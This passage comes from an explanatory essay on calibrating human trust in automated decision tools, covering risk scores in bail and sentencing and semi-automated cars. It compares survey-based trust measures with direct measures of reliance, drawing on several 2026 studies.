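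Removing the person has drawbacks that accuracy figures on past cases don't fully capture. Nobody would notice the broken leg, or a fault in the tool like the one that produced wrong scores in Allegheny County. A defendant would have no one to ask for reasons, and no one could weigh aims that the score leaves out, such as leniency towards the young. The driver of a Level 3 car is also its fallback, so a manufacturer can't remove the driver without building a car that copes with its own failures, which amounts to a Level 4 car.

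An agency can avoid some of these problems by automating only part of the work. In the example with 60 clear and 40 doubtful cases, the form's result could be final in the clear cases, and the judge could decide the rest. Together they would again get 85 right, and the judge would never have to choose when to trust the form. She would still need a way to reopen a clear case when a decisive new fact emerges. Kentucky divided cases in a similar way when it automatically released low-level arrestees, although officials chose those cases by type of offence and not by how certain a tool's prediction was.

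### Should designers aim at trust at all?

Researchers disagree about whether these remedies should aim at trust. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, argue that measuring people's readiness to trust a system before they use it can reveal problems early enough to correct them. They surveyed 938 people who had watched short videos about facial recognition for policing or for payments. Participants filled in a nine-item trust questionnaire and chose a phrase such as "I mostly trust it". The researchers used the answers to work out score ranges for different levels of trust. They generally recommend aiming for moderate-to-high trust, because they take very low scores as a sign of problems with the system and very high ones as a sign of possible overtrust.

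Aiming for moderately high trust in general conflicts with the definition of calibration, because that is too much trust for a bad system. Beltrão and colleagues concede that context matters and that it is uncertain how much a readiness to trust affects behaviour. Their participants rated systems they had seen only on video, and the ranges don't depend on how well either system works.

Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated doesn't show whether they rely on a tool appropriately. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 users in South Korea and found that those who thought their trust matched a system's performance also reported relying on it more. Rehman points out that this result shows neither actual calibration nor appropriate reliance. A person who trusts a poor system too much could give the same answers as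 someone who rightly trusts a good one.

Raees and Papangelis would measure reliance directly, by recording whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. They argue that someone may trust a system highly without ever examining its advice, or distrust a system but have to use it. Feng likewise makes appropriate reliance the goal in driving. A driver may gladly hand over control but be unable to take it back, or may distrust the car but be able to intervene. On this view, trust is useful to the extent that it helps explain and support appropriate reliance.

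Defenders of trust measures can reasonably reply that reliance can be impossible to assess until a failure occurs. In the Dutch road study, drivers' ratings showed that some still expected Level 2 cars to cope with a deer, and researchers didn't have to wait for an encounter with one to learn this. Scoring reliance also requires knowing which of a tool's outputs were right, and nobody knows this for detained defendants. Trust ratings are easier to collect, but judging whether they are too high or too low also requires a record of the tool's performance.

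Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibrating trust suits well-defined problems, with known options and a correct answer, but misleads people in other problems. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm approaching. An app correctly recommends the shorter path, but the path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust matched the app's accuracy at finding short paths, but the more important question was whether to look for the shortest path, wait or turn back. Benk and Sokol want software to help people work out their goals and how to decide, as well as which option to choose.

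They consider the objection that a better formal model could rescue calibration by specifying the costs of each error and the best possible decision. They reply that such a model works only once someone has defined the problem. They also concede that people naturally judge decisions by their results, and that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success.

Benk and Sokol's argument also applies to direct measures of reliance, because these too presuppose a right answer. How much it matters depends on the decision. Deciding whether a car can steer around an obstacle is close to a well-defined problem, and so is deciding bail when the law allows the judge to consider only the risk of misconduct. Sentencing is much less well defined, as shown by Virginia's judges treating youth as a reason for leniency. Benk and Sokol do not test their alternative, software that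 helps a judge structure such a decision, so it is unknown whether it would lead to better sentences.
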